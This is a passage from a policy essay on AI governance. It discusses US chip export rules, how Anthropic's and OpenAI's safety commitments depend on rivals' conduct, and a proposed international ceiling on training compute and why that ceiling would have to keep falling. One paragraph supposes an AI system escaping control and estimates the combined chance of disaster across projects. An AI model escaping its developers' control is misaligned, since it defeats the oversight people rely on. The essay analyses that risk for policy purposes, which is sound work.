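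The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it such powers, which suggests officials doubted it already had them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies define danger as fixed levels of capability, but some of their promises depend on what other companies do. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promises to pause only if it has a significant lead over its competitors.

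OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a narrower condition, under which a rival's actions can change the safeguards OpenAI requires but not its capability levels. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

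The main argument for such conditions is that a company is responsible for the difference it makes. If criminals can already get the same help from a model without safeguards, one more company's restraint prevents little harm. A careful company that stops alone may also lose the lead to a less careful one, along with the influence over standards and laws that the lead brings. A promise that a company would break under pressure gives false reassurance, so it may be better to state the exception in advance.

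The strength of the first argument depends on the danger. A terrorist group that already has one capable, unguarded model gains little from a second. But suppose the danger is that an AI system escapes, and that each poorly controlled project has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. A second project raises the total chance from 5% to 9.75%, and ten projects raise it to about 40%, so a rival's recklessness hardly reduces the risk that another company adds. A condition tied to rivals is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control.

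The size of a company's lead also limits how long it can pause without losing that lead. A promise to pause only with a significant lead gives a company time for safety work when it is well ahead, but none when the race is close. Companies also have the most reason to cut corners in close races, so the promise is weakest when an outsider would most want it.

These conditions also leave much to the company's judgement. "Significant" could mean two months or a year, and a company usually cannot see its rivals' unreleased models, so mistakes are likely. For example, a company that believed recent commentary about China catching up might abandon a pause even though its lead was large enough to continue it. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts and announce any change guards against such mistakes better than a general reference to leads does.

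If several companies adopt conditions like OpenAI's, the least careful developer of a dangerous model can lower the safeguards required of all of them. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, most companies are at 8, and a newcomer with no such commitment releases an equally capable model at 2. Each of the others may then drop to just above 2, unless it judges that doing so would meaningfully increase the risk. That judgement is then the only thing keeping safeguards high, and the people who make it have a commercial interest in the outcome.

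A coordinated commitment avoids some of these problems, because no company has to stop alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, which would let competitors coordinate on safety without breaking competition law. Such an agreement would still have to specify how to measure the slowdown. If all companies agreed to slow down by the same proportion, the ratios between them would stay the same. A common ceiling would let the followers catch up, so the leader would have more reason to refuse it.

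### Why a ceiling on training has to fall

The most ambitious proposals would cap training compute everywhere. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The aim is to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until it can be built safely, possibly for decades.

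The harm would come at a fixed level of ability, but nobody knows how much compute it would take to get there, so Scher and colleagues choose a low ceiling. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would already have been illegal to train. But the capability allowed under the ceiling rises over time, because the effective compute of a run at the ceiling keeps growing. At a threefold yearly gain, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has ten times the effective compute after about two years. At a tenfold gain, this takes one year. To keep capability constant, the coalition would have to divide the ceiling by the yearly gain every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

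The following estimates of how soon this becomes impractical are not from the proposal. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of the ceiling. A falling ceiling would reach that amount after about 18 months at g = 3, or eight months at g = 10. From then on, someone could break it with unmonitored chips. After roughly five and a half years at g = 3, or two and a half at g = 10, a single RTX 5090 gaming card could break it in a year of running, if its limited memory were not an obstacle.

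Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring home computers would be undesirable even if it were possible. They would instead keep g close to 1 by prohibiting research that makes general AI more capable. If this held progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, the compute allowed under a constant ceiling would take almost nine years to become ten times as effective. The ceiling might also slow progress, since researchers would have less compute for testing new methods at scale.

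They also give reasons other than steady progress for restricting research. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could weaken the agreement with little warning. Other approaches to AI might need far less compute from the start, and then no ceiling in FLOP would stop those approaches.

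Research is much harder to inspect than a data centre. The proposal relies on few people having the necessary skills, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These measures might catch a large programme that needed many experts and test runs, but they would be much less likely to catch a few people with a good idea. Governments also could not withdraw a better method once somebody had published it.

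The restrictions would also seriously intrude on scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues say they are normally a bad idea and defend them only because they consider the alternative worse. Someone who doubts that superhuman AI is close, or that it would be so dangerous, has good reason to reject the restrictions. The same person might still accept a ceiling for the few years in which it could slow the leading companies without any limits on research.

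Scher and colleagues admit that under a common ceiling the United States would also give up its technological lead, since American and Chinese developers could both train up to the same limit. The country with more chips would still keep much of its advantage in compute, because it could run more copies of the permitted models or run each one longer on a problem.
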